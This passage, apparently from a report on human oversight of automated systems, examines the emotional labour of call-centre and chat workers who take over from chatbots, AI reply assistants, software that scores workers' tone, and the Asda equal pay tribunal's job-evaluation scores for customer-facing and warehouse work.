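Taking over from a bot may make deep acting harder. Hochschild's flight attendants could think of a difficult passenger as a guest, and a call-centre worker might think of the caller as someone a machine has treated badly. This is easier when the caller blames the machine than when the caller accuses the worker of hiding behind it. A worker who has also had to ask the caller to repeat the whole story may have little attention left for sympathy and fall back on a polite script. None of the Korean surveys measured surface acting, so this is a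 guess about why the calls are tiring.

### When AI helps the worker

In other experiments, AI has improved customer service conversations. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support workers as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Workers with access to it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager. *Generative AI in Action* notes that average customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved changed little in that study.

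*Generative AI in Action* reports a similar experiment at Alibaba. Over four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new chat workers had access to an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

| Change on average | From having access | From using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
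| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (out of 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Customer returned within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

The effects of using the suggestions are about four times as large as the effects of having access to them, because workers with access used them in only 21.5% of their chats. Customers came back about as often as before because the assistant let workers explain refusals faster and more pleasantly but didn't change Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer.

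The effect varied widely between workers. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of workers who had previously scored lowest and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth who had scored highest. When the highest-rated workers used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly, and customers were more likely to return within ten minutes. The researchers think the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served these workers well.

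The gain for the lowest-rated workers looks suspiciously large. A month of poor ratings is partly bad luck, so their scores would normally recover somewhat without help. A comparison with equally low-rated workers who had no assistant should remove that effect. But the assisted group's ratings rose by 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the researchers attribute all of that and slightly more to the assistant, which implies that the ratings would not have recovered at all without it.

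Newer workers also benefited most in a year-long experiment by Zhang and Narayandas, which covered 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that workers with AI suggestions replied 22% faster and sent more messages. Their replies also scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, with the largest rise in empathy. The suggestions were particularly useful when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, because they helped workers find out why and offer an alternative.

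### Why assistance and takeover can have opposite effects

These results and those from the Taobao takeovers can both be right, because the experiments made different comparisons. In the Taobao takeovers, customers who had become frustrated with a chatbot gave much lower ratings even after a person stepped in. That study compared customers who had started with a chatbot with customers who had started with a person, so it measured the harm from putting a chatbot first. In Alibaba's assistant experiment, every customer had already been through a chatbot, and the comparison was between workers with and without AI help, so it measured the benefit of giving workers the tool.

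Customers also see a bot's answer even when it has misunderstood their question, whereas a worker can delete an assistant's mistaken suggestion before the customer sees it. In the terms used for breast screening, the worker using an assistant is in the loop, because nothing is sent without them.

That protection depends on workers noticing bad suggestions, but workers at Alibaba were not very selective. The lowest-rated group used 40.4% of suggestions that matched the problem they later recorded and 37.0% of those that didn't. The highest-rated group used 19.7% and 15.5%. So private correction probably explains only part of the benefit. Starting the conversation quickly may matter more, because workers with the assistant also replied faster at the end of the chat, after the assistant had stopped making suggestions.

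A very fast reply can backfire during a takeover, though, because it may look like another bot's, as Zhang and Narayandas found. Korean callers who ask whether a worker is human have the same suspicion. A tool that helps workers with new enquiries may therefore need to work differently when a bot has already failed to resolve the enquiry.

None of these experiments measured exhaustion. Workers should need less surface acting when customers are more polite, and help with wording should leave them more attention for the person they're talking to. But an employer can fill the time saved with more conversations. The power company's workers liked their assistant overall because they had less to remember, but they also had to correct forms it had filled in badly. Qin and colleagues could not tell whether the tool had reduced or increased the psychological burden.

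### Software that scores the worker's tone

When a call-centre worker takes over from one AI system, another may assess their work. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 UK call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of workers said their employer recorded their voices constantly. The recording typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software rates the emotion in a conversation, but the 81.3% figure measures only recording.

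The worker steps in when the bot fails, while scoring software monitors the worker. Human oversight, in the sense used so far, happens only if a manager can check and change the software's score.

Union representatives said that scores based on sentiment could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. Managers and suppliers usually assured workers that the software analysed only the technical content of calls. Many representatives doubted this and feared that it marked people down for their tone or accent, or for being neurodivergent. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation since the software was introduced.

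Workers in Korea described the criteria in more detail. Kim Hyun-ju told The Korea Times that AI checks how often workers use phrases such as "That must have been inconvenient", whether they mix polite and formal verb endings at a ratio of about six to four, and whether their voices stay near a particular pitch. One system deducted points because it mistook the number 18 for a swear word. Some companies rank workers by these scores and pay them accordingly.

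Hochschild described employers' control over workers' emotional conduct as one feature of emotional labour, and this monitoring software extends that control to every sentence workers say. It can record whether a worker said a sympathetic phrase at the right pitch, but not whether the worker meant it. Workers therefore have a reason to perfect the outward display of sympathy, which is the kind of acting associated with exhaustion.

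Employers argue that scoring every call is fairer than having a supervisor listen to two or three. It does reduce random error, but it doesn't remove consistent bias. If the scores a worker's calls deserve typically vary by 20 points around their average, an average based on three calls will typically be out by about 12 points (20/√3), while one based on 2,500 calls will be out by 0.4 (20/√2,500). But if the software takes 5 points off every call because of the worker's accent, the average will still be 5 points too low after 2,500 calls. Supervisors can be biased too, but a worker can at least move to another supervisor's team.

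Takeovers add another source of unfairness. If the software counts the caller's anger against the worker, somebody who takes over many calls from a failing bot will be penalised for its mistakes and score worse than an equally good colleague who takes over fewer. Pannini and Benassi don't say whether British scores depend on the caller's mood, and workers who can't see the criteria have no way to find out.

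In some of the British call centres, workers could ask a manager to review a low score, but in others this was hard to arrange. Pannini and Benassi found that workers seemed less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and managers could correct it. This is an impression from interviews, and employers that allow appeals may also treat their staff better in other ways.

Appeals are a sensible way to choose scores to check, because the worker was on the call and often knows when a score is wrong. But nobody appeals against a score that is too high, so those errors remain. Where pay depends on rank, workers who are too busy or too nervous to appeal may fall behind colleagues who do. Managers also have to know what the software was measuring when they overturn a score, but many of the managers seemed to understand little about how it worked. They could correct an obvious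 error such as the number 18, but would have trouble spotting a small deduction for an accent on every call.

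## How job evaluation scores customer-facing and warehouse work: the Asda case

Job evaluation scores a job regardless of who does it, whereas software that scores a call-centre worker's tone measures how well one person does the job. The evaluator gives the job points for factors such as knowledge, physical effort and responsibility, and adds them up.

The Employment Tribunals' January 2025 equal pay judgment in *Brierley & others v. Asda Stores Limited* scores customer-facing and warehouse jobs in great detail. It covers work at Asda, a British supermarket chain, between August 2008 and June 2014. The case was not about AI, but a shop worker and a depot worker in it both looked after automated equipment for part of their time, and depot pickers followed automated voice instructions. Their scores give some idea of how an evaluator might treat people who oversee such systems now.

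### How factor scoring works

A sound scheme measures every significant demand exactly once. Jobs with a lot of emotional strain will score too low if the scheme leaves that strain out, and too high if the scheme counts it under two headings.

One task can make several demands on a worker. A picker who drives a truck around a depot has to know the rules of the road, take care of the machine, avoid hitting colleagues, steer and concentrate. When a worker deals with an angry customer, Asda's experts put the skill of handling the conversation under communication, because it concerns the worker's effect on the customer, and the strain under emotional demands, because it concerns the customer's effect on the worker.

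Evaluators ignore how a particular worker feels. A 15 kg box makes the same physical demand on a strong person as on a weak one, and a rude customer makes the same emotional demand on a patient worker as on a nervous one. The experts in the Asda case also agreed to leave out pleasant feelings. A shop worker may enjoy reuniting a lost child with a parent, but the enjoyment doesn't reduce the job's score.

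The tribunal's final scheme had eleven equally weighted factors, each with up to five levels worth 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points.

### The claims against Asda

Asda's shop workers, who were mostly women, claimed the same pay as its depot workers, who were mostly men. One basis for such a claim under the Equality Act 2010 is that the two jobs are of equal value, judged by demands such as effort, skill and decision-making.

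The tribunal, a judge sitting with two lay members, compared 14 shop jobs with the work of 17 depot workers. Some of the jobs had changed over the years or had optional extra duties, so the tribunal scored 16 versions of the shop jobs and 32 of the depot jobs, which makes 512 possible comparisons. According to the Employment Tribunals' press summary, the hearing lasted 58 days and consisted mostly of expert evidence.

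The tribunal appointed a team of independent experts, the law firm Leigh Day instructed a second team for the shop workers, and Asda instructed a third. The tribunal found the independent experts' scheme hard to apply, so it mostly used the framework built by Asda's experts but changed many of the scores they had given. Asda's experts had found only one of the 14 shop jobs, Section Leader, equal to any depot job, while the tribunal found 12 equal to at least one.

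The shop workers had to prove that their work was equal, and "nearly equal" was not enough. In other discrimination claims, the burden of proof can shift to the employer. The tribunal cited an earlier ruling, in a claim against the supermarket chain Tesco, that this shift doesn't help claimants establish equal value.

### What counted as an emotional demand

The three teams disagreed about emotional demands more than about almost anything else. The independent experts had no separate factor for them. They thought the communication factor covered dealing with people, the mental demands factor covered the pressure of targets, and an emotional factor was better suited to jobs such as social work. The tribunal found that the experts had measured only the skill needed for difficult conversations and the effect of those conversations on concentration, not the emotional strain.

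Leigh Day's experts proposed a factor that covered only dealing with people outside the worker's own team. Nearly all the depot workers scored at the lowest level because they rarely met such people. Asda's experts defined the factor more broadly, as the demands of dealing with sources of stress and "the requirement to use resilience and emotional energy". They scored the stress of dealing with people and the stress of performance targets separately, and used the higher score.

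| Points | Dealing with people | Performance targets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Leading others, often with difficult and sensitive decisions | No definition, because no job fitted |
| 40 | Mainly resolving other people's problems, with frequent stressful behaviour | Challenging personal targets, constant monitoring and a real likelihood of sanctions |
| 30 | Keeping up a positive manner, with frequent difficult behaviour | A notional level that no job fitted |
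| 20 | Infrequent or low-level difficult behaviour | Targets that are easy to meet, with limited consequences |
| 10 | Limited contact and few demands | No targets, or very flexible ones |

The tribunal chose this definition because it was the only one that included the stress of targets. But it rejected the way Asda's experts had applied it. They had given every depot worker without supervisory duties 40 points, whether they worked to targets one day a week or all week. The tribunal thought that if targets had really caused so much anxiety, the difference between one day and five would have mattered.

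Asda's own records also suggested milder pressure. Of about 1,000 workers at the Lutterworth depot, 352 had a recorded conversation with a supervisor about their performance. Only 32 received counselling, the first formal step, and four had to attend a disciplinary hearing.

### Smiling at customers and working to targets

The tribunal judged ordinary shop work and ordinary depot work about equally demanding emotionally and gave each 20 points. Shop workers were on display for most of their shift and knew that Asda wanted them to look cheerful. Managers and mystery shoppers (people paid to pose as customers) observed them. The workers faced occasional rudeness and, every few months, real hostility, and never knew which customer it would come from next.

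Depot workers had to work fast even when they didn't feel well. If something held them up, they needed an explanation ready in case a supervisor challenged them, possibly in front of a colleague, so some kept notes of every interruption. Depot workers also resented colleagues who picked the easy loads to meet their own targets.

The tribunal gave two reasons for not scoring the depot work higher. First, the depot workers didn't have to hide what they felt. One could sound his horn to show his annoyance, while "store workers had to keep smiling". The tribunal held that a job is more demanding if the worker has to control an emotion as well as feel it, which is close to Hochschild's idea of emotional labour. Second, the depot workers had some control over the cause of their worry, since they could catch up by working faster. Working faster would make the job harder physically and mentally,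 but that would be scored under the physical and mental factors.

The argument about control is weaker for people who were already working as fast as they could. The tribunal accepted that missing targets must have been severely demoralising for them. But all the depot workers in the sample had passed their probation, and people who consistently fell short soon left, so the score of 20 describes the job for people who could do it.

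Of the 48 versions of the jobs, 41 scored 20. Section Leader scored 40. The Customer Service Desk job, both versions of the Service Host job, and two versions of a depot supervisor's job scored 30. Edible Grocery, whose worker filled shelves on night shifts and met only one or two customers a shift, scored 10.

How often customers were rude doesn't explain these scores very well. The Employment Tribunals judgment records that the woman who stocked the chilled aisles met low-level rudeness once or twice a day, and her job scored 20. The Service Host met it only about once a week, but her job scored 30, probably because checkout staff passed her the complaints they couldn't resolve. The Customer Service Desk worker also took over complaints from colleagues, and her job scored 30 too, although she met low-level rudeness every day and more hostile behaviour about twice a week.

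### Two workers who looked after machines

Once a week, the Service Host supervised ten self-scan tills and four hybrid checkouts for anything from a few hours to a full shift. On other days she covered them for 15 to 30 minutes while colleagues took breaks. She fixed common faults and watched for customers who switched price labels or scanned something cheaper than what they put in the bag. The rest of the time she managed queues, sent staff to tills and dealt with problems at the checkouts.

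At the Lutterworth depot, Marcin Uchanski spent some of his time on an automated system that stacked trays of goods onto wheeled platforms. He fed in empty platforms, took away full ones and dealt with trays the machine rejected. He learned to do this in one day. His other work included picking, sorting goods and clearing waste.

The Employment Tribunals' appendix of scores allows a comparison with three people who had no such duties. Malcolm Opelt, the lowest-scoring of the depot workers, picked cases of goods. The Service Host's scores exclude the time she spent covering the Customer Service Desk, and Uchanski's scores cover his job up to March 2011.

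| Factor | Customer Service Desk | Service Host | Checkout | Uchanski | Opelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Problem-solving | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Responsibility for assets | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Health and safety | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Communication | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Emotional demands | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mental demands | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
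| Responsibility for others | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Physical skills | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Physical demands | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Working conditions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **340** | **310** | **240** | **290** | **260** |

The Customer Service Desk job scored 80 points more than Opelt's, even though Opelt's scored 60 more on the three physical factors. The desk job led by 40 points on problem-solving and 30 on communication but only 10 on emotional demands, so having to stay calm counted for much less than knowing what to say and do. The desk worker could offer up to £15 as a goodwill gesture and up to £30 for minor injuries or losses, and had to decide when a complaint was serious enough to pass on.

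Opelt's low problem-solving score is relevant to people who override algorithms. He received instructions through a headset on which shelf to go to and how many cases to take. But he also had to stack the pallet safely, and a colleague with the same equipment sometimes ended a job early because the stack was becoming dangerously tall. That colleague only just scored 20 for problem-solving. The packers at Alibaba who chose a bigger box than the software prescribed would probably score about the same.

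The tribunal used "mental demands" to mean the effort of conscious thought. Asda's experts had said that the Service Host's self-scan duties needed only low concentration. Under questioning, their witness accepted that watching the self-scan tills needed moderate concentration, the same level the experts had given to driving a truck around the depot. The tribunal scored whole jobs, so the final figures don't separate the value of watching the tills from the rest of the Service Host's work.

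### How Checkout caught up with a depot picker

The tribunal found the checkout job and Opelt's depot job equal, although checkout scored 240 points and Opelt's job scored 260. It used a procedure for close cases, which applied when a depot job was ahead by no more than 20 points, or two levels.

Some jobs only just reach a level. The tribunal marked these scores as marginal. A marginal score still earned full points, but in a close case the tribunal checked whether the depot job was ahead only because more of its scores had landed on the right side of a line. It then compared the jobs on responsibility for customer goodwill, a demand that none of the eleven factors covered. For a close case, the calculation was

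adjusted shop total = shop total + 10 × (*m*depot − *m*shop) + *g*

Here *m* is the number of marginal scores each job had, and *g* is 10 if the shop job clearly had more responsibility for goodwill. The jobs were equal if the adjusted shop total was at least as high as the depot total.

Opelt's job had two marginal scores, for physical skills and working conditions, and Checkout had none. Checkout's adjusted total was 240 + 20 + 10 = 270, above the 260 for Opelt's job. Even without the adjustment, the two jobs would have tied at 240 if Opelt's had just missed those two levels.

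Goodwill mattered because Asda told its staff that the average customer spent £105,000 there over a lifetime. Leigh Day's experts wanted a full factor for customer service. The tribunal refused because depot workers also helped retain customers by keeping prices down and shelves full, and it had too few facts to score that contribution across all the jobs. But it thought some differences were obvious. An unpleasant exchange at the till can put a customer off directly, while several other people would have to miss a mistake by Opelt before a customer found an empty shelf.

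Without the goodwill points, shop workers would have lost 13 of the comparisons they won. Goodwill, a demand that the experts couldn't agree how to measure, therefore changed the result of more comparisons than the emotional factor did.

### What the emotional factor changed

The table removes emotional demands from every total to show how much that factor mattered. No score for emotional demands was marginal, so the rest of the calculation stays the same. The totals in the table depend on the assumption that the tribunal would still have given customer-facing jobs the same 10 points for goodwill in close cases.

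| Shop job | Total | Total without emotional demands | Comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section Leader | 440 | 400 | 2 |
| Customer Service Desk | 340 | 310 | 4 |
| Service Host, with desk duties | 340 | 310 | 4 |
| Service Host, without desk duties | 310 | 280 | 1 |
| Checkout | 240 | 220 | 0 |
| Edible Grocery | 220 | 210 | 0 |

Eleven of the 512 comparisons would change, all to the shop workers' disadvantage. The Customer Service Desk job would no longer equal one version of each of four depot workers' jobs (Makin, Sayeed, Beaumont and McDonough). The Section Leader job would lose to those of a depot supervisor and a worker in the freezer section. No shop job would win any additional comparisons. Edible Grocery, which scored lowest on emotional demands, would get closer to Opelt's job, but its score of 210 would still be too far below his 240 to change the result.

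This count is based on the tribunal's reasoning and scores. The formal order at the front of the judgment, read literally, also makes the Service Host without desk duties equal to several depot jobs that scored between 340 and 360. That can't be right, because the Service Host job scored 310 and the rule allows a gap of no more than 20 points. The tribunal had warned that a judgment of this size would contain mistakes.

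Removing the factor makes no difference to Checkout, because Opelt's job had the same emotional score. But Checkout's only win depended on how the tribunal scored the factor. If the tribunal had accepted Asda's 40 points for depot targets, Opelt's total would have been 280, and Checkout would have lost by 40 points. Another 10 points for the strain of serving customers would still have left Checkout out of range.

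### What equal value leaves open

Winning on equal value didn't entitle the shop workers to more money straight away. Asda and the claimants' lawyers still had to apply the findings to thousands of other workers. Asda could also try to show that a "material factor" other than sex discrimination explained the difference in pay. An employer might argue that it has to pay market rates to attract warehouse staff.

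In an equal pay claim by its shop workers, the clothing retailer Next argued that market rates explained why its warehouse staff earned more. The tribunals had to decide whether this was a lawful reason even where the jobs were of equal value. If the market has always paid little for dealing with customers, an employer that relies on market rates may be repeating the undervaluation that the workers are challenging.

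### The NHS scheme and the EU directive

The National Health Service (NHS) job evaluation scheme separates mental effort from emotional effort. Mental effort covers concentration, including the effect of interruptions and unpredictable work. Emotional effort covers work that most people would find distressing. According to the Employment Tribunals judgment, the second level of emotional effort includes occasionally seeing a dead body or writing a report about child abuse. By that standard, dealing with a rude shopper does not count as emotional effort. The scheme puts aggressive behaviour by patients and relatives under working conditions, alongside hazards and unpleasant surroundings.

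The NHS scheme also gives these factors much less weight. Mental effort and emotional effort are worth at most 25 points each out of 1,000, while knowledge and training can earn 240. In the Asda scheme, emotional demands were worth up to 50 points out of 550, or 9% of the maximum, compared with 2.5% in the NHS. A chatbot supervisor scored on the NHS scale would get almost nothing for dealing with angry customers, although a hospital has good reason to reserve its top levels for people who tell families about a death.

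A similar scheme used in British local government defines emotional demands as those that may leave a worker upset, grieved or angry, but excludes the stress of deadlines and the effect of verbal abuse. Each scheme's designers decide whether an insult counts as an emotional demand, a poor working condition or neither.

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, sets out four criteria for comparing jobs: skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. Employers may add others that are relevant to the job. The directive also states that "relevant soft skills shall not be undervalued", but it doesn't require a separate emotional factor. An employer could comply by giving a chat worker more points for communication while still treating abuse as part of the job. The worker has a better argument for counting the strain under "effort",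 because soft skills cover what a worker can do, not the strain of having to do it.

### Whether employers pay for emotional labour

Economists expect employers to pay extra for unpleasant work, because otherwise people would choose something easier. This extra pay is called a compensating wage differential. For emotional labour, it seems to exist only in some jobs. In *Emotional Labor Demands and Compensating Wage Differentials*, Glomb, Kammeyer-Mueller and Rotundo (2004) compared occupations and found that more emotional labour went with higher pay where cognitive demands were high, but with lower pay where they were low.

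A lawyer may therefore be paid extra for calming frightened clients, even if a checkout worker gets nothing extra for calming angry shoppers. The study can't establish why. Employers may undervalue work they associate with women, or people who like dealing with the public may accept lower pay for it. Workers with few alternatives may also be unable to hold out for higher pay.

England, Budig and Folbre (2002) found a similar pay penalty for care work, such as teaching and nursing, in *Wages of Virtue*. They followed the same people over time, which helps to rule out the possibility that care workers would earn less in any job. Care work is a broader category than emotional labour, and their results don't cover shop or call-centre work specifically. But both studies give job evaluators a reason not to use market pay to measure how demanding a customer-facing job is.

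### How subjective the scores are

The usual objection to scoring emotional demands is that the scores are a matter of opinion, and the Asda case provides plenty of support for it. Using the same job descriptions, the shop workers' experts put nearly all the depot workers at the lowest of five levels, while Asda's experts put them at the second highest. Each team's scores favoured the side that had instructed it.

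The independent experts had no such interest. They scored each job separately and compared results, and when they disagreed, they changed the definition of the level until the scores matched. This made the scoring more consistent, but it meant their agreement was no longer good evidence that the definition was right.

They also preferred things that anyone could count, such as how long a job takes to learn, because a count leaves less room for bias. The tribunal liked the aim but found that a count could fail to measure what mattered. For health and safety, they relied on whether a job had safety procedures, and every job did. Counting rude customers would be more informative, but it would score work in the chilled aisles well above the Service Host, and the tribunal decided the reverse.

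The objection also applies to the other factors. Asda's experts rated driving a depot truck, at no more than 10.5 km an hour, as needing more concentration than reading. The tribunal thought the experts had overvalued the driving. Leaving out emotional demands because they are hard to measure would also be a judgement, since it would treat them as the same in every job.

Errors in the individual scores can add up. If each of a job's eleven scores is typically out by 5 points, or half a level, and the errors are unrelated, the gap between two jobs' totals would typically be out by about 23 points (5 × √22). That is more than the 20-point margin the tribunal used for close cases. An evaluator who overrates a factor probably does so for both jobs, which would cancel out some of the error. Even so, a difference of 10 or 20 points is weak evidence that one job is more demanding, and the tribunal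 was right to look at such cases again.

### An illustration with two overseers

The invented example below applies the Asda scheme to two people who oversee automated systems. One works in a warehouse, checks whether each order fits the box that software has chosen for it, and changes the box if it doesn't. The other works in an office and takes over chats from a chatbot after customers become angry. Neither has any marginal scores.

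| Factor | Packing overseer | Chat overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 20 | 30 |
| Problem-solving | 20 | 40 |
| Responsibility for assets | 20 | 20 |
| Health and safety | 30 | 10 |
| Communication | 10 | 40 |
| Emotional demands | 20 | 30 |
| Mental demands | 20 | 30 |
| Responsibility for others | 10 | 10 |
| Physical skills | 20 | 10 |
| Physical demands | 40 | 10 |
| Working conditions | 40 | 10 |
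| **Total** | **250** | **240** |

The packing overseer gets 20 for emotional demands, as the depot workers did, because of targets. The chat overseer gets 30, as the worker on the Customer Service Desk did. The chat overseer gets only 10 for working conditions, because the tribunal said it would have placed an office one level below the shop floor.

The packing overseer is 10 points ahead, but 10 extra points for the chat overseer's clear lead on customer goodwill would make the jobs equal. Without the emotional factor, the packing overseer would lead by 230 to 210, and the extra 10 points would not close the gap. The chat overseer's claim therefore depends on whether the scheme counts emotional demands.

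An evaluator could reasonably give the chat overseer 40. Asda's experts reserved that level for jobs that mainly consist of resolving other people's problems and involve frequent stressful behaviour, which describes this job well. The two jobs would then tie at 250 without any adjustment. But the tribunal gave 40 only to the Section Leader, who managed a team of about 90, so an evaluator who followed its example would probably keep the score at 30.

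"Frequent" is also a broad term here, because Asda's experts used it for anything that happened more than once a month. Taobao's chatbot supervisors, who each received about three emotional escalations in 17 days, would meet that standard, and so would someone who received thirty a day.

A colleague who took over only calm chats that were too difficult for the chatbot would need the same knowledge and much the same communication skills. With 20 points for emotional demands, that job would score 230, so in this example the customers' anger adds 10 points, about 4% of the chat overseer's total. Even with the points for goodwill, the calm-chat job would score lower than the packing overseer's.

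## Designing systems and jobs for different kinds of oversight

The right design for an oversight job depends partly on the consequences of delay. A radiologist can leave a difficult scan until after lunch without harming the patient, but if a chat worker leaves an angry customer waiting for ten minutes, the customer may leave. The table compares six of the jobs covered so far. Its ratings of physical, cognitive and emotional demands are rough judgements, because nobody has scored these jobs on one scale.

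| | Breast screening | Packing | Clearing robot faults | Supervising a chatbot | Self-checkout | Taking over calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Missed cancer or needless recall | Goods don't fit, or the box costs too much | Stopped robot or dropped item | Wrong answer or dissatisfied customer | Unpaid item or false alarm | Unsolved problem or angry caller |
| Is there a right answer? | Yes, but it may take two years to emerge | Yes, once the company decides which costs count | Yes | For the query, but not for how to calm the customer | For the payment, but not for how to approach the shopper | For the query, but not for how to calm the caller |
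| Does delay make recovery harder? | Over months | Slightly | Output is lost, but the repair is usually no harder | Probably, within minutes | Yes, once the shopper leaves | Probably, while the caller is stuck with the bot |
| Who is present? | Nobody affected | Nobody affected | Nobody affected | Customer, in writing | Customer, in person | Customer, by voice |
| What can the overseer change? | The decision to recall | The box | The machine's condition | The answer, and some refunds | The sale, but seldom a theft | The answer, but seldom the company's rules |
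| Physical demands | Low | High | High | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Cognitive demands | High | Low to moderate | Low for a jam, high for a repair | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Emotional demands | Low while reading | Low to moderate, from targets | Low to moderate, from targets | High in angry chats | High in confrontations | High |

### Where cognitive and emotional work overlap

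The jobs with the highest emotional demands still involve a lot of cognitive work, and one action can meet both emotional and cognitive demands. When the Taobao worker noticed that a customer's refund was missing the service fee, returning the fee corrected the error and pleased the customer. But the two demands can conflict at a self-checkout, where a shopper may take a check for unpaid items as an accusation.

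Noticing anger is also a detection task. Alibaba's software had to identify frustrated customers from their wording and, like a radiologist looking for tumours, it could miss some and wrongly flag others. But a few minutes' delay in deciding may make a customer angrier, while it doesn't make a tumour grow.

A task can also lack an agreed right answer without upsetting anyone. The university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant disagreed about what a good answer looked like, so they needed an agreed standard, but they had no angry students to calm. A call-centre worker may know exactly what the company's rule is and still face a caller who is furious about it. That worker needs patience and perhaps permission to bend the rule.

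### When to hand a task to a person

Software that monitors a chatbot can wait for clear evidence that a chat is failing, or call a worker while the evidence is still weak. Let *p* be the chance that the chat will fail without help, *L* the value of rescuing it and *c* the cost of a needless transfer. Let *r*₁ be the chance that a worker can rescue a failing chat now, and *r*₂ the chance once the failure is certain. Transferring the chat now is better than waiting if

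*p*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)*L* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If waiting doesn't reduce the chance of a rescue, the left side is zero and the software should wait. The more waiting reduces that chance, the less evidence the software should require.

In a hypothetical example, 90 of 1,000 chats will fail without human help. With a fixed error threshold, the system transfers a chat to a person only when failure is certain. With an earlier threshold, it transfers 300 chats, including all 90 that would fail.

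| | Fixed threshold | Earlier threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chats transferred | 90 | 300 |
| Needless transfers | 0 | 210 |
| Chats rescued if the chance stays at 80% | 72 | 72 |
| Chats rescued if the chance falls from 80% to 30% | 27 | 72 |

The 210 needless transfers achieve nothing if delay does no harm. If delay lowers the chance of recovery, accepting them saves 45 more chats, or one for about every 4.7 needless transfers. At four minutes per needless transfer, each extra chat saved takes about 19 minutes of work. A company might accept that for a customer disputing a large payment but not for one asking when a parcel will arrive.

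Waiting makes more sense for a stowing robot, because an item on the warehouse floor is usually no harder to pick up ten minutes later. For chats, nobody yet knows how quickly the chance of recovery falls. Alibaba would need to estimate *r*₁ − *r*₂ before choosing a threshold, which it could do by varying the threshold at random.

Earlier transfers also take up the time of the workers who handle them. In the example, the number of transfers more than triples. If no worker is free, the customer waits in a queue and the transfer happens late anyway. The software should therefore transfer chats more readily when workers have time and require stronger evidence when they are busy.

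EDPS points out that a system may continue despite registering high uncertainty unless its designers have given it an explicit way to pass the case to a person. The simplest way to let customers force a transfer is a button that connects them to a worker. Some customers will use it to reargue a refusal, but that seems better than what happened with the Korean voice bot, which repeated its opening question until the call cut off.

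People can also intervene before the system starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who oversee AI agents that write software. The developers monitored the agents and reviewed finished code, but they also set limits beforehand and planned the work with the agents. Twelve of them worked for the same company as the researchers, so other developers may work differently. Alibaba set a similar limit when it gave its chatbot only standard queries. Choosing those queries well prevents some failures, so customers don't have to wait for a person to fix them.

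### What the overseer needs to know at the handover

A worker who takes over a chat from a chatbot needs to know what the customer wants, what the chatbot has told or promised them, what is still unresolved, and why the software transferred the chat. At South Korea's tax service, Nam Mi-kyung often had to ask people why they had called.

A full transcript is useful but slow to read, especially for someone handling other chats. A two-line summary above it would help. If the chatbot writes the summary, though, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the failure, so the summary should quote the customer's own description of the problem.

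Telling workers why the software transferred a chat would help them decide whether to begin with the order details or an apology. Alibaba's software already identifies whether the reason was an unsuitable request or a frustrated customer. But if Wang and colleagues are right that workers put in less effort when they think a customer is already lost, an "angry customer" label could reduce their effort. A specific account, such as "the chatbot gave the wrong refund total twice", would give the worker something to fix. Alibaba could compare the two kinds of message in an experiment.

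In breast screening, the timing of information matters as much as its content. The German software showed its safety-net alert only after the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious, so the radiologist's first look was independent. Chat workers need the history before they can reply, so an independent first look is of little use to them. A technician at a stopped robot needs to know what the machine was doing when it stopped and whether it could move again while someone is reaching into it.

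Workers need time to absorb even a good handover. According to research cited by the EDPS, people may not be ready to take control when a system hands it to them. A chat service can tell the customer that a person is reading the conversation. A phone service could show the worker a summary ten seconds before connecting the call, a short delay compared with the time a caller would need to explain everything again.

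### The power to make amends

An overseer who understands a problem may still be able to do no more than apologise. The worker on Asda's Customer Service Desk could give up to £15 as a goodwill gesture without asking anyone. Chat and call-centre workers who deal with the consequences of a bot's mistakes need similar authority.

Managers can undermine this power without formally removing it. The EDPS argues that operators can exercise real control only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding the system. For example, a worker who expects to be questioned about every refund will probably offer few.

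Paying customers because they are angry may teach others to act angry. A company could reduce this risk by tying compensation to its own mistakes, for example by paying a fixed sum whenever its chatbot gives a customer wrong information about a payment. Calm and furious customers would then get the same amount, and workers would need to use judgement only in unusual cases.

Self-checkout attendants may be safer if they are allowed to overlook a low-value item that a shopper may not have paid for. With a £2 item, for example, the attendant wouldn't have to choose between accusing the shopper and ignoring the shop's rules. The limit would have to be low, because overlooking expensive goods would invite theft.

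### How many tasks one person can watch

Fan-out gives a rough upper limit on how many robots one person can look after, if the robots can safely wait. It is less suitable for estimating how many customers one person can serve, because helping a customer may take longer after they have waited.

Suppose that takeovers reach one worker at random times and last five minutes on average, with a wide spread. A standard queueing formula gives the following waits:

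- If the worker is busy half the time, half the customers have to wait, and the average wait is 5 minutes.
- If the worker is busy 80% of the time, four in five have to wait, and the average is 20 minutes.

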